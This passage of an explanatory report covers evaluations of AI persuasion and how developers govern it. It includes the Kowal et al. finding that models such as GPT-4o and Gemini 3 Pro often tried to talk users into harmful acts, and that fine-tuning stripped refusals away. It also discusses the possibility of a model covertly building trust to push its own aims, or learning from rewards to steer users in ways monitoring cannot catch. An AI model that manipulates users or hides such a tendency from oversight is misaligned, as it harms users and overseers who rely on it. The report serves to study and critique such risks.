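3. After each reply, one AI grader checks whether the model refused, and another decides whether the reply tried to persuade the user.
4. The conversation continues for three rounds.

Kowal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. All of them argued for the harmless statements every time. When asked to persuade a user to commit plainly harmful acts, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 almost always refused, while GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help them commit the same acts, it refused all 100 times. Its safety training had apparently covered helping with a crime much better than persuading someone else to commit one.

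Such replies broke the companies' own rules. Google's guidelines for Gemini prohibited inciting violence, and OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited false claims and sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's constitution for its models did not mention persuasion directly, but it told them not to encourage illegal, violent or unethical behaviour.

The researchers told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported tests of newer models. The table shows how often each model tried to persuade the user to commit plainly harmful acts.

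| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 30–35% | Gemini 3 Pro: nearly always |

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore shown that a developer can train a capable model to refuse these requests. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. The rate was 75% when the prompt left out two sentences, one saying that the model's life depended on it and one calling the conversation a research study. Rates also rose and fell between earlier Gemini releases, so the 2026 results are a poor guide to the models that have since replaced those tested.

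GPT-4o seems to be a sound grader of whether a reply attempts to persuade. Three researchers labelled a sample of replies, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority view 84% of the time, though only 77% on plainly harmful acts. When other models did the grading, GPT-4o's own rate of attempts on those acts varied only between 56% and 65%. But GPT-4o could not grade how hard a model was trying. When the researchers instructed models to persuade at one of 100 strengths, it identified the right strength just 2% of the time. Begmuratov partially reproduced the study with four open models, which argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases.

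The test's main limitation is that it tells the model to persuade. It measures whether the model follows a harmful instruction, and a model that always refuses such instructions might still steer a user who only wanted advice. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model could build a user's trust and then covertly push its own aims, which their test would not catch.

A low score also doesn't indicate how skilled a model is at persuasion. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for harmful acts, but the next version, Opus 4.6, was the most persuasive model in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments. Anyone able to retrain a model can also remove its refusals. After the researchers did this to GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service for customising models, its rate of persuasion attempts rose to at least 93% for every type of harmful act.

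### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would test its most capable models for catastrophic risks, including persuasion, before releasing them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its description of the highest risk level, "Critical", as content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their own interests. At the time, OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk in any category was above "medium". A February update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025) still listed persuasion among these categories.

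Two months later, it removed the category. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible way for the harm to happen.
- Tests can measure the capability behind it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm was not already possible with older tools.
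- The harm is immediate, or nobody could stop or repair it once it began.

OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. Severity and immediacy seem most likely. A campaign that slowly changed millions of people's beliefs could do great damage without any deaths clearly traceable to it. Persuasion meets the second criterion fairly well, because researchers can measure it in people, which they can't do with a biological attack.

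OpenAI also argues that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It now relies on its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It supports standards and laws for labelling where content came from. Labels might help someone who sees a faked video, but they do little for someone who already knows she is talking to ChatGPT.

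*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the update. An AI safety researcher at another organisation thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and its harm is vaguer than that of a chemical attack. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states, even if most users were safe.

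Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from testing for the extreme kind. This seems the strongest criticism, because if a model could talk almost anyone into anything, monitoring its use after release would be a bad way to find out. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as one of its "research categories", which it created for risks that don't yet meet the five conditions. OpenAI's defence is stronger for current models, because their effects in experiments mostly fade and political campaigns that use them reach few people.

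Monitoring also works better against misuse by users than against a tendency in the model itself. Investigators can find a network of fake accounts, as OpenAI has done. But if training had made a model slightly more likely to steer everybody, no user would be breaking a rule, and no single conversation would look unusual.

### The European code

Regulation has since led OpenAI to address persuasion in its published documents again. In May 2026, the company released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code expects developers to describe how they assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models. One of the four such risks OpenAI lists is harmful manipulation, which it defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence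 operations and election interference.

The document sets out three levels of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand, so it evidently believes it can meet the code without a persuasion trial before each release. Some Members of the European Parliament had worried about this kind of outcome. According to Goldman and Kahn, these members complained that a draft of the code, in April 2025, had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

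### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google DeepMind must review the evidence that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

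That definition gives no figure for how far beliefs have to move. The company told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that it had developed new evaluations with human participants. In 2026 it published the study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues. Google DeepMind (2026) says that measuring both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well the manipulation works should help in designing safeguards. It also describes the threshold as exploratory.

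A commentary on the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the company still relies mostly on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show why that matters. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but said it had seen no evidence that the model was better at manipulation. In the same results, the average odds that a participant's belief changed were roughly double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the test had so few data points that the difference could have been due to chance.

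A doubling that might be due to chance does not show that persuasiveness stayed the same. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the newer model really was more persuasive. A larger trial could have settled the question, but a company that treats an inconclusive result as reassuring has little reason to pay for one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also puts manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Its threshold for manipulation therefore mainly covers people who use a model to manipulate others. A chatbot that had learned from its rewards to steer its own users would not clearly count as misuse.

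### Testing a model during its training

Even an excellent trial of a finished model can't show what its training selected for. The table gives invented results for two models, with persuasive impact in percentage points after each stage of post-training.

| Stage just completed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on human preferences | 11 | 6 |
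| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 12 | 12 |

Testing only the released versions of Models A and B would show that they are equally persuasive, but not how they became so. Model A's persuasiveness increased most when raters' approval was the reward, which suggests that training selected for persuasion indirectly. Most of Model B's increase came from training on problems with checkable answers, which suggests that it became more persuasive by becoming more capable.

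To get such figures, a developer would save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, before and after each stage. It would then run the same trial on every checkpoint, with the same issues and instructions, and assign participants to checkpoints at random. Half of the conversations would include an instruction to persuade and half would not, to separate the model's ability to persuade from its tendency to do so without being told. The developer would also need to measure general ability and accuracy at each checkpoint. If persuasiveness rose at a stage that rewarded the model for making sales or changing minds, direct selection would be the obvious explanation.

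Safety training complicates comparisons between checkpoints, because a later one may refuse to argue for something that an earlier one argued for well. OpenAI tests for other dangerous capabilities using versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, and the same approach would work for persuasion.

A jump in persuasiveness after preference training could come from rewarding answers that raters approve of, or from the model learning to follow instructions and stay on the subject. To help separate these causes, the developer could repeat the stage from the same checkpoint with a verifiable reward instead. A training stage may also only bring out a skill that the model learned earlier from text, in which case the developer would learn when the skill appeared but not where it came from.

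The cost would be modest for a large company. If people's final ratings typically differ by about 20 points from what their first ratings predict, a trial needs roughly 1,600 people per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Three checkpoints would take under 5,000 people, far fewer than took part in the study of 19 models.

None of the developers' tests described above follows one model through its training in this way. OpenAI provides for testing a checkpoint during development if a model might pose a severe risk before release, but only for the risks it tracks, which no longer include persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues came close by comparing two versions of GPT-4o, but both were finished products. Wen and colleagues tested models before and after RLHF, but didn't measure their effect on people's opinions. Outside researchers could run the full trial on open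 models whose developers release a copy from each stage of training, but only the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have the checkpoints for those models.
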